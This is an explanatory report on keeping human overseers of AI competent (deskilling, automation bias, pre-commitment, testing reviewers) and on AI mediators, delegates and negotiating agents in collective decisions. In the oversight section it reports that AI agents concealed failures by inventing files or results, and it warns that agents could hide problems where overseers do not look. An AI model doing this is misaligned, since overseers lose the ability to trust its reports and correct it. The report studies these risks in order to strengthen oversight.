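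Neither side estimates the delay, and the sceptics are probably right that it would be small if benchmarks and interfaces were the only change. But complementary AI has a second advantage that doesn't depend on delaying automation. A loan officer who interviews the applicant while the AI checks the documents contributes something to every case, and the bank doesn't have to pay them to stay alert for an error that comes once in a thousand files. The arrangement lasts only while the interview improves the decision or the law requires an interview. The objection about the last 10% of a task also partly supports Douglas's case, because that part is often the hardest to automate, and until AI can do it the bank has to keep someone who understands the work.

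## How can human overseers stay competent when AI does most of the work?

Keeping someone who understands the work is hard because people learn a skill, such as judging loans, by practicing it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called it an "irony of automation" that a machine that handles routine cases leaves people the rare difficult ones and takes away the practice that would prepare them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

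An officer at the hypothetical bank could miss a bad AI decision for three reasons. An officer who used to assess applications by hand may have lost the skill, which researchers call deskilling. A recruit who has only ever reviewed AI decisions may never have learned it. An officer who has the skill may still not use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. These cases would look the same to the bank, but practice does little for an officer who already has the skill and defers to the AI anyway.

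### Skills that fade

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

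The study can't show that AI caused the fall. If doctors used the AI mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, for example, they would have found fewer in the remaining examinations even if their skill hadn't changed. The journal has since published a correction, and *The Institutional Window* notes that other researchers dispute the causal interpretation.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

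| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors seemed to keep some of their improvement, but this effect disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven doctors had found fewer polyps than the group's average at the start. These three did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

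These results are reassuring but leave room for doubt. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall to about 23%, which would be proportionally almost as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian trial also ignored polyps under 5 millimetres, and in a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, much of the AI's benefit came from very small adenomas. Doctors could have become less alert to those, and the Norwegian figures would not show it. Since the AI did not help the experienced doctors while it was on, they may also have relied on it too little to lose any skill.

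Some skills probably fade faster than others. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, cites research showing that airline pilots in automated cockpits got worse at skills they rarely practised, especially cognitive ones such as navigation and remembering procedures. A loan officer might similarly stay quick at finding documents but get worse at working out what an unusual set of them means.

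### Skills that never form

Evidence that AI can stop people from learning is stronger, because several experiments randomly assigned people to work with or without AI. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study connected with Anthropic, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, as InfoQ (2026) reported, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest in debugging, the skill people need to find faults in AI-written code.

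Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
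| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may simply have asked more questions. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it can't show what anyone would remember a month later.

Larger experiments had similar results. In a trial with roughly 1,000 high-school students, summarised in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), access to a GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version of the tutor that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this loss. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that, among 1,222 people, 10 to 15 minutes of AI help with arithmetic or reading made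 them do worse and give up more often once the help was removed. People don't forget arithmetic that quickly, so this experiment probably measured a loss of effort rather than skill.

Working with AI does not always weaken people's skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes call-centre workers who, when their AI assistant broke down, still handled chats faster than they had before they used it. Training against chess computers raised players' ratings by about 11 points a year, perhaps because the computer replaced only the opponent and players still had to think for themselves. Patent lawyers who had drafted with AI for three months were then given a task to do without it. Senior lawyers outperformed colleagues who had not used AI. Junior lawyers did no better on average, but more of them did either well or badly, possibly because AI had taught some and done the work for others.

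Yao's own study followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site and looked for traces typical of AI use, such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed these traces more strongly improved slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. Yao found no clear link among users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI, and suggests that such contests select people who use AI to help them practise rather than as a substitute for practice. However, Yao could not observe AI use directly, and strong programmers also solve problems at the first attempt.

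An employer could go years without noticing that newer staff lack skills. A bank's results, for example, could stay good until its experienced officers retired. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on AI adoption are much better for measuring how people use the skills they already have than whether newcomers are developing any.

### Skills that people have but don't use

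*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether radiologists would follow wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had invented the suggestions, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

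| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in practice, since 30% is a very high error rate and no patient depended on the ratings. It also compares only good advice with bad advice, so it can't show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have misjudged without any advice.

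In a smaller study that Sánchez reviews, ten British specialists read 60 breast examinations with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without it and 39% with it. The researchers had chosen an unusually large number of cases that the AI got wrong, so the figures don't describe ordinary screening. But they suggest that people can overlook a problem because a machine has not flagged it, which is the most likely way for a loan officer to miss an error in a file that looks ordinary.

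Teaching people about AI may not prevent this. In a trial Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given suggestions without them. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the effect without removing it.

### How much practice is enough?

*The Institutional Window* gives a simple model of how much work people must do to keep a skill. Let h be the share of cases that a person works through with real engagement, and π (pi) the share that the AI gets wrong. The model assumes that people learn only from engaging with a case in which the AI fails, so they gain φ × π × h, where φ (phi) is the learning rate. Skill decays at a rate γ (gamma) over the remaining cases, so they lose γ × (1 − h). Skill therefore holds steady or grows if

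φπh ≥ γ(1 − h).

Collecting the terms with h on one side gives h(φπ + γ) ≥ γ, and therefore

smallest share of engaged work = γ / (φπ + γ).

With γ = 0.1 and φ = 1, the share is 50% if the AI fails in 10% of cases and 91% if it fails in 1%. A bank whose AI fails in 1% of cases would need its officers to work through 91 of every 100 files, leaving little reason to use the AI. The paper's own estimates range from 75% for auditing and software development to 92% for radiology.

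These figures are so high mainly because the model assumes that nobody learns anything from a case the AI gets right. The paper also considers what happens if such a case teaches a fraction κ (kappa) as much as a failure does. Learning then becomes φ × (π + κ(1 − π)) × h, and the smallest share changes a great deal:

| AI's failure rate | Correct cases teach nothing | A tenth as much as failures | Half as much | Equally much |
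|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 34% | 15% | 9% |
| 1% | 91% | 48% | 17% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 50% | 17% | 9% |

If correct cases teach even a tenth as much as failures, the requirement levels off near 50%, however reliable the AI becomes. The paper argues that this ratio, κ, is close to zero and cites the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. But they measured whether radiologists followed wrong suggestions, not what they learned from checking correct ones. An officer who decides a file before seeing the AI's answer practises the whole skill whether or not the AI is right, so κ should be much higher for this kind of work.

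An experiment with logic puzzles supports this distinction. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) let people buy hints from a simulated AI and tested them without it before and afterwards. Among the 124 participants, those who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking for help improved more. Once the researchers accounted for that share, how often people asked made no difference. But people chose how long to persist, so the better learners may simply have been more persistent.

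The model also treats competence as a single quantity with constant rates of learning and decay, although the pilots' navigation faded faster than other skills. Its rates are rough calibrations, not measurements of real overseers. The formula describes how to keep a skill, so a recruit still building one needs to do more than the minimum.

### Working without the AI

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work unaided. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* recommends that institutions require this, and compares it to requiring pilots to fly regularly without autopilot. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and in 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let them fly by hand more often. If thinking skills fade fastest, though, a bank would need to switch off the AI's recommendation and also have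 its officers find the relevant evidence in the documents and decide what it means.

On the most favourable assumption in the table, 9% of files would be enough, or about one working day in eleven. The Polish study is a reason not to rely on such a figure. Its doctors still did hundreds of colonoscopies without AI after AI was introduced, so if the AI did cause their decline, regular unaided work did not prevent it.

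Simulators can provide the practice with failures that ordinary work no longer does. Airlines use them to rehearse emergencies that most pilots never face, and a bank could build exercises from its AI's past mistakes. In the strictest version of the model, raising the share of failures that officers encounter from 1% to 30% cuts the engaged work they need from 91% of cases to 25%. But a simulator prepares people only for failures that its designers know about, so an officer who has practised on forged payslips may not recognise a new kind of fraud.

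### Answering before the AI does

Asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the AI's helps keep them in practice and discourages them from deferring to the AI. Mitchell and colleagues call this pre-commitment. It keeps the AI's answer from becoming the starting point for a reviewer's thinking, and it leaves a record of how often the reviewer would have been right alone. A bank could use that record to notice a decline in reviewers' skill without giving a separate exam.

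The drawback is that this method may take longer. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* combined studies of scans for lung nodules and found that seeing the AI's marks only after a first reading added about 78 seconds per case, though the estimate is uncertain enough that the true increase could be zero. At that rate, an officer with 200 files a day would need more than four extra hours. The bank might therefore reserve the method for a sample of files and for decisions with serious consequences. Hurried officers could also enter a careless first answer and change it once they see the AI's, so the bank would need to track how often they switch and whether their new answers are right.

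Feedback can also change how people use AI while leaving them free to ask it for anything. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026), 704 people practised fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Some saw messages between exercises describing how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. The messages roughly halved the odds of requesting a complete answer and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI by about 50%. A points system that rewarded people for using less help had no detectable effect on requests or test success. The test came soon after practice, and experienced officers may respond differently from people practising fractions. However, such messages would cost a bank very little.

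### Testing the overseers

An officer's results with AI are a poor guide to what the officer could do alone. In the puzzle experiment, predictions based on AI users' scores with the AI overestimated how well they did afterwards. Trattner proposes testing people on new cases, after a delay and without the AI, and comparing them with people who spent the same time practising unaided. Without that comparison group, an employer could mistake slow learning for lost skill.

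To detect deference, a bank would need a second test in which officers review files with the AI on and some of its recommendations deliberately wrong. An officer who fails only this test needs different working conditions rather than more practice. The bank could plant these errors in daily work, as it might already do to keep reviewers attentive. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed error as a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining.

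Certifying overseers on the basis of such tests would be more meaningful than certifying them for attending a course, but the tests have to be long and well supervised. On a test with 20 errors, an officer who normally finds 80% would find 16 on average, but scores from 13 to 19 would be normal, so one short test could easily miss a moderate decline. Supervision is needed because some people cheat. In an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after explicit warnings.

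### Designing the job around the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers and employers have left most of the burden of oversight to users. They say an AI agent should make people think at important moments, for instance by asking what assumption an approval depends on. It should also group related actions so that a reviewer can judge them together, and ask for fewer approvals of trivial steps. Employers, in their view, should limit the length of reviewing sessions, rotate people between work with and without AI, and bar anyone who benefits from an approval from granting it. Session limits and rotation work even when reviewers don't notice that their attention is failing.

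Mitchell and colleagues also propose monitoring the reviewers. If officers approve files faster and faster while the files get no simpler, they have probably stopped reading closely. Monitoring would be useful to the bank, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that it is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use to judge performance.

Poor oversight may also change the AI, because developers often train AI systems on signs of user approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could favour agents that write confident, simplified plans, which are harder to review critically. Mitchell and colleagues therefore want developers to check approvals against independent measures of oversight before treating them as evidence of good work. This feedback loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and do not show it happening in a deployed agent.

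Their remedies come mostly from research on aviation, medicine and human-computer interaction, and nobody has yet tested the whole set on people who oversee AI agents. Some critics expect people to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person has to follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adjust. The cases of the Norwegian doctors and the call-centre workers suggest that decline isn't inevitable, but both groups used AI that helped with one narrow task and left them in charge of the rest.

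### Overseeing an AI that knows more

Practice can preserve officers' skills, but it can't keep them level with an AI that keeps improving. Once the gap is large, having a person judge every answer can make the results worse. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why access to GPT-4 helped the physicians so little. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can check a highlighted spot on a scan by looking at it.

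People still play chess superbly decades after computers surpassed the best players, partly because tournaments ban computer help. But a grandmaster would be of little use approving or rejecting a modern chess program's moves. Preserving human skill is therefore not enough to keep people in control of a much better system, although it may let them do the work themselves if the system fails.

People can oversee an AI system without matching its judgment of individual cases. Sánchez describes an algorithm that US health organisations used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted patients' costs and used them as a measure of illness. Less money had been spent on Black patients than on other patients who were equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients. In a simulation, replacing cost with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected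 from 17.7% to 46.5%. Finding this flaw required someone to ask what the algorithm was predicting and whether its users wanted that, and being better than the algorithm at predicting costs would not have helped.

Overseers also need to understand results across many cases. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. An evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors who saw one alert at a time could not have known these rates. A bank could compare defaults, refusals and appeals across groups of applicants, even if no officer could improve on the AI's decision on any single application.

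This kind of oversight has limits. Loans can take years to default, and a bank can't learn whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway. The figures also have to be true. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or results, and warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could hide problems. People who can't follow an AI's reasoning therefore need sources of information that the AI doesn't control.

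Overseers also need to know how to run the institution differently. RAND's researchers want organisations to test this as part of checking whether human decision-making could be restored. The bank's lending committee may not need to understand every refusal, but it needs to know what the system is optimising for and which applicants its mistakes harm. It also needs staff who can put a different policy into effect if the committee chooses one.

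## Can AI strengthen collective decisions instead of replacing them?

A lending committee that wants a different policy first has to agree on one, and AI might help with that too. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States reworked the rules for allocating donated kidneys. They arrived at a formula that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it, but the process took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. If AI could shorten such work to months, people could revise many more of the rules that govern them.

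Douglas, who worked with Kulveit and colleagues, wants developers to favour AI that makes society better at steering itself. Douglas's examples are superhuman mediation, bargaining and arbitration; synthesis of enormous amounts of information; better mechanisms for collective decisions; and some automated research and augmentation of human abilities.

Privacy-preserving disclosure lets people use a secret without revealing it. For example, a seller who would accept $300,000 for a house and a buyer who would pay $320,000 could each tell their limit to an AI system, which would report only that a deal was possible. Provable neutrality would let each of them check that the system wasn't secretly working for the other. Cryptography can help prove which program ran and what instructions it had, but it can't prove that the program is unbiased.

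AI delegates could negotiate agreements that are too much work for people to organise themselves. Suppose a factory earns $30,000 a year from a night shift whose noise costs each of 1,000 neighbours $50. Everyone would be better off if each neighbour paid the factory $40 to stop, but nobody is going to organise 1,000 payments without such help. Douglas thinks that nearly frictionless bargaining would greatly weaken many dangers from AI, though not all of them. However, the neighbours would each need $40 to offer, and gradual disempowerment could leave people with little.

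Douglas gives few details of how to build any of this. Researchers have made the most progress on mediation.

### How the Habermas Machine works

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues describe an AI mediator they built at Google DeepMind in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement by reasoning together under fair conditions. The mediator works with small groups, usually of five, whose members never talk to each other directly.

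Suppose a group considers whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each member spends five minutes writing a private opinion. One language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model, trained on how earlier participants ranked statements, predicts how each member would rank the drafts. The system uses these predictions to simulate an election and shows the group the most successful drafts.

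The members then rank the drafts themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner. Each member writes a criticism of it, and the machine uses the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the members also rank. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes.

The voting rule, called the Schulze method, compares drafts in pairs so that similar ones don't split the vote. In an ordinary vote among seven people, four who want a compromise might divide evenly between two wordings of it, and a rival draft would win with three votes. In pairwise comparisons, either wording beats the rival by four to three.

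The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a group member who had some training as a mediator and could earn a bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. These mediators weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine would outperform a professional.

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of an issue, so a group that splits 80 to 20 scores 60. The average score rose by about eight points after mediation, roughly equivalent to four people in every hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger. In one set of groups, the share that agreed unanimously rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read each other's opinions. But it also rose in rounds where a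 human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the increase may be due more to private mediation than to AI.

The machine helped groups agree without ignoring minorities. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and an analysis of the texts found that their opinions received 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms. People's own views still moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

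In a virtual citizens' assembly, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine issues. Support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit didn't change. Unlike real citizens' assemblies, this one did not hear from experts. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that the Habermas Machine gives participants no information about the issue. An ill-informed group may therefore produce a well-written but ill-informed statement.

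### Does AI mediation hold up?

Later experiments tested AI in live group discussions, with mixed results. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling these facts. In some groups, an AI facilitator summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and challenged early agreement. It didn't know the facts about the candidates.

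All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of groups with the facilitator, compared with 32.6% of groups without it. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed on average 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. They were also much more likely to vote unanimously. Since Córdova and colleagues counted only unanimous correct choices as successes, part of the gain may come from groups that would otherwise have split.

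Many political questions have no right answer for a group to find. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. People preferred discussions with a facilitator, mainly because they found them more inclusive, but the transcripts showed that participation was no more equal. Groups had only five minutes per discussion, which may have been too short for a facilitator to help. The results are still a warning, because people trusted the process more in the same conditions in which the AI influenced their decisions.

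Other critics object to the goal of consensus. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the philosopher Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had already replied to a similar worry in 2024, arguing that a group statement can record a disagreement and that people may endorse it because they consider the process fair.

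Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* examines the idea of democracy built into the machine. Such ideas enter partly through the choice of voting rule. Suppose four members of a group rate statement A at 9 out of 10 and the fifth rates it at 1, while statement B gets four 6s and a 5. A rule that averages the ratings picks A, while a rule that considers only the least satisfied member picks B. DeepMind's researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier system, but no amount of data about the group could settle which was fairer.

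In 2026 Tessler and colleagues warned that a statement designed to please thousands of people might say very little, and that nobody could easily check whether it reflected what those people wrote. They propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then across each group of ten tables, then across all 100. Residents could check the statement from their own table. But a view held by 10% of residents might have one supporter at every table and disappear in the first round, so whoever assigns the seats could affect the result.

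Many people may also refuse to take part. In an experiment with a representative sample of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI than one run by humans, and they expected the AI-run deliberation to be worse. If people who distrust AI stay away, the participants will no longer represent the public.

### Mapping opinions and forecasting consequences

Governments have more experience with tools that map opinions without producing a joint statement. On the platform Pol.is, people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. They can't reply to each other, which limits quarrels. Software then groups people who vote alike and searches for statements that appeal to all the groups.

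One way to do this is to score each statement by multiplying its levels of support in the different groups. Suppose 80 people form one group and 20 form another. If 90% of the first group and 20% of the second support a statement, it has 76% support overall but scores only 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. A statement with 70% support in each group scores 0.49 and ranks higher. A large group therefore can't push its favourite statement to the top just by having more members.

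Taiwan used the platform Pol.is in 2015 to consult the public on regulating Uber, and the government later adopted several points on which participants agreed, including insurance and licensing requirements. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents in and around Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Pol.is to submit about 4,000 ideas for the area's future and cast more than a million votes on them. AI helped summarise the results. Tessler and colleagues note that such platforms capture little of the reasoning behind people's votes. The platforms also leave officials free to pick only the popular ideas they already liked.

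Forecasting tools help with another part of a decision, predicting what each option would lead to. The bank's committee might ask how many more borrowers would default if it relaxed its income rule. In 2024, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues had 991 people make forecasts with AI assistants. The groups with an advanced assistant were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose weaker assistant gave no numerical predictions.

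One of the advanced assistants was deliberately overconfident, and it helped about as much as the good one. People may have benefited simply from having a number to question. That is encouraging for accuracy, but it also suggests that a committee might not notice when its forecasts come from a poor source. A forecast leaves the committee to decide how many defaults to accept in return for lending to more people. The committee should also choose which policies to forecast.

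### How well can a delegate represent someone?

An AI delegate goes further than a mediator or a forecasting tool because it acts while the person is absent. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI delegates deliberate for their users. Each delegate interviews its user and saves notes. It regularly checks the open discussions and joins one when it judges that its notes are sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, may propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The Schulze method then selects a winner. Users can edit anything their delegate has written.

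The delegates' opinions were suspiciously alike. Within a discussion, their similarity averaged 0.745 (1 means identical) when delegates wrote from their notes, and 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the AI model's own tendencies were replacing what the delegates knew about their users.

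A much larger test supports this suspicion. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a language model each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked both the model and the person new questions from 19 studies. The table compares these "digital twins" with models that had less information. An accuracy of 1 means the model always matched the person. The correlation measures how well the model predicted which people would give higher or lower answers than others.

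| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Age, income, politics and other demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Hundreds of personal answers therefore barely improved accuracy over a demographic stereotype. An earlier project built twins from two-hour interviews and reported that they predicted people's answers 85% as accurately as people reproduced their own. It also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across different answers by the same person. A model can do well on that measure by predicting answers that are popular with everyone, while a delegate has to predict how its user differs from other people.

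The errors also don't cancel out across a population. On a typical question, the twins' average answer was about as far from the true average as you would expect if you asked only ten people. Adding more twins wouldn't help much, because they share the same distortions. The models date from 2025, and better ones may do better, but for now a city would learn more about its residents' views by asking a small random sample of them.

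Delegates may be more useful for narrower political choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) explores giving each citizen an agent that could vote on their behalf, and tests six models on people's policy preferences from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. In a 2024 paper on such data, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo found that models predicted people's choices better than the assumption that everyone supports their candidate's entire programme. A delegate could therefore express some views that a vote for a party does not express.

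AI could also stand in for people who don't vote. *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) used more than 50,000 AI personas to estimate how abstainers would have voted in elections and in decisions about city budgets. Voting methods designed to treat minorities fairly were less affected by the AI's errors than simple majority voting, but the paper concludes that nothing can replace people's participation.

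Groups of AI delegates may also agree too easily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents the starting answers of people from 100 groups that had discussed a logic puzzle. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did. Even in comparisons that reduced this difference, the AI groups reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. Agreement among the agents did not indicate that their answer was right.

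### When delegates bargain

Bargaining gives a delegate a clearer task, since it's easier to say what someone wants to pay than what they think about immigration. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that recommended moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plans, and one with a delegate that could move without asking. Players could ignore the AI on any turn.

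Players preferred the adviser but earned the most when they had access to the delegate. Earlier groups without AI had captured about 54% of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, though the increase was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing several kinds of AI. Roughly half of the advantage went to people who had not used the delegate, because other players' delegates made them better offers. All the delegates ran on the same model, so this benefit to non-users may not hold when the models differ.

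Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows what can happen when people's AI agents run on different models. Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and AI agents then traded for them without further instructions. The employees carried out the deals from one market, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The other markets were simulated, and in some of them Anthropic randomly assigned people either Opus 4.5, its best model at the time, or the weaker Haiku 4.5.

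For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price of $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. The employees didn't notice the disadvantage of having Haiku. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and 11 of the 28 people who had used both ranked their results with Haiku higher.

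The employees were volunteers trading snowboards and ping-pong balls with colleagues, so the differences might be larger or smaller in a real market. But a bank can usually afford a better model than its loan applicants can. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that unequal access to agents could create new differences in power, since people can delegate complex tasks to agents on a large scale and agents can compete directly with each other. If losers can't tell they have lost, they won't complain or look for a better agent.

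Giving everyone the same model would not remove all the differences in results. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), where people wrote the instructions for agents that negotiated for them, results varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. Some people were much better than others at telling an agent what they wanted. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) likewise found, across about 120,000 negotiations, that an agent's warmth, dominance and planning affected how well it did. In Project Deal, however, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

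A marketplace or a court could reduce these gaps by giving both sides the same model and interviewing both with equal care. It could also rerun each negotiation with the models swapped and tell people if the result changed. But an applicant who urgently needs a loan would still be in a weaker position than the bank.

### Who chooses the options, and who watches?

An AI mediator can influence a group through the drafts it offers, a form of the agenda control that Moon and Boudreaux describe. The 2024 version of the Habermas Machine avoided exact duplicates but had no mechanism to make its drafts cover the range of members' opinions. Members can criticise the winning draft, but they can vote only for drafts the machine has written.

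Designers could let members submit their own drafts, as Habermolt does for delegates. Low and colleagues compared Habermolt with nine other ways of producing a group statement. According to two AI judges, Habermolt's statements represented the delegates' views best but were vague. A single model instructed to be specific wrote the most practical statements, but one judge thought they matched the delegates' views less well. A group could also give the same opinions to several mediators from different companies. If one mediator's options consistently differed from the others', members would have reason to ask why.

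A more serious concern with delegates is that people may stop taking part. Of the 91 Habermolt users whose delegates ran on the site and had submitted opinions, only eight had ever corrected an opinion, despite weekly emails that pointed out possible errors. Correcting a delegate's notes affects its future opinions but leaves the old ones in place. When someone proposes a new statement, the site places it in the middle of each existing delegate's ranking until the delegate reconsiders. The winning statement can therefore depend partly on preferences that neither the user nor the delegate has expressed.

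Defenders of delegates can reply that people already leave most decisions to elected representatives, and that a delegate gives them some say in matters they would otherwise ignore. This argument is good for small decisions, such as a library's opening hours, but weaker for decisions that require people to learn something or change their minds. Low and colleagues acknowledge that much of the value of deliberation lies in how it changes participants, and that users who send a delegate miss most of this. A delegate that briefs its user and asks for a decision would save less time but keep the user involved.

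Faster democracy might also make manipulation more rewarding, which is part of why Kulveit and colleagues worry about direct democracy. Douglas adds that institutions already shape what people want and vote for. AI can clearly change political opinions. In experiments with 5,000 Americans, *Beyond argumentation* found that an AI system that asked people to explain their reasons moderated extreme views on one kind of gun regulation. Many people would welcome that change, but someone could also design a conversation to make views more extreme.

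Delay offers some protection. If a law needed two public votes six months apart, a campaign that shifted opinion for two weeks could not pass it. But a slow change in what people read and value would survive the delay, and faster voting would then only help turn it into law. Mediation is somewhat safer than instant referendums in this respect, because members have to respond to each other's reasons, but AI could still influence them through the mediator.

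### What if everyone's AI writes to the government?

Public agencies often have to invite comments on new rules and answer the important points, and people already abuse this process. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules on internet access. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student. In 2019 another student submitted 1,001 AI-written comments on a healthcare proposal in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments, and people who tried to identify them did no better than chance.

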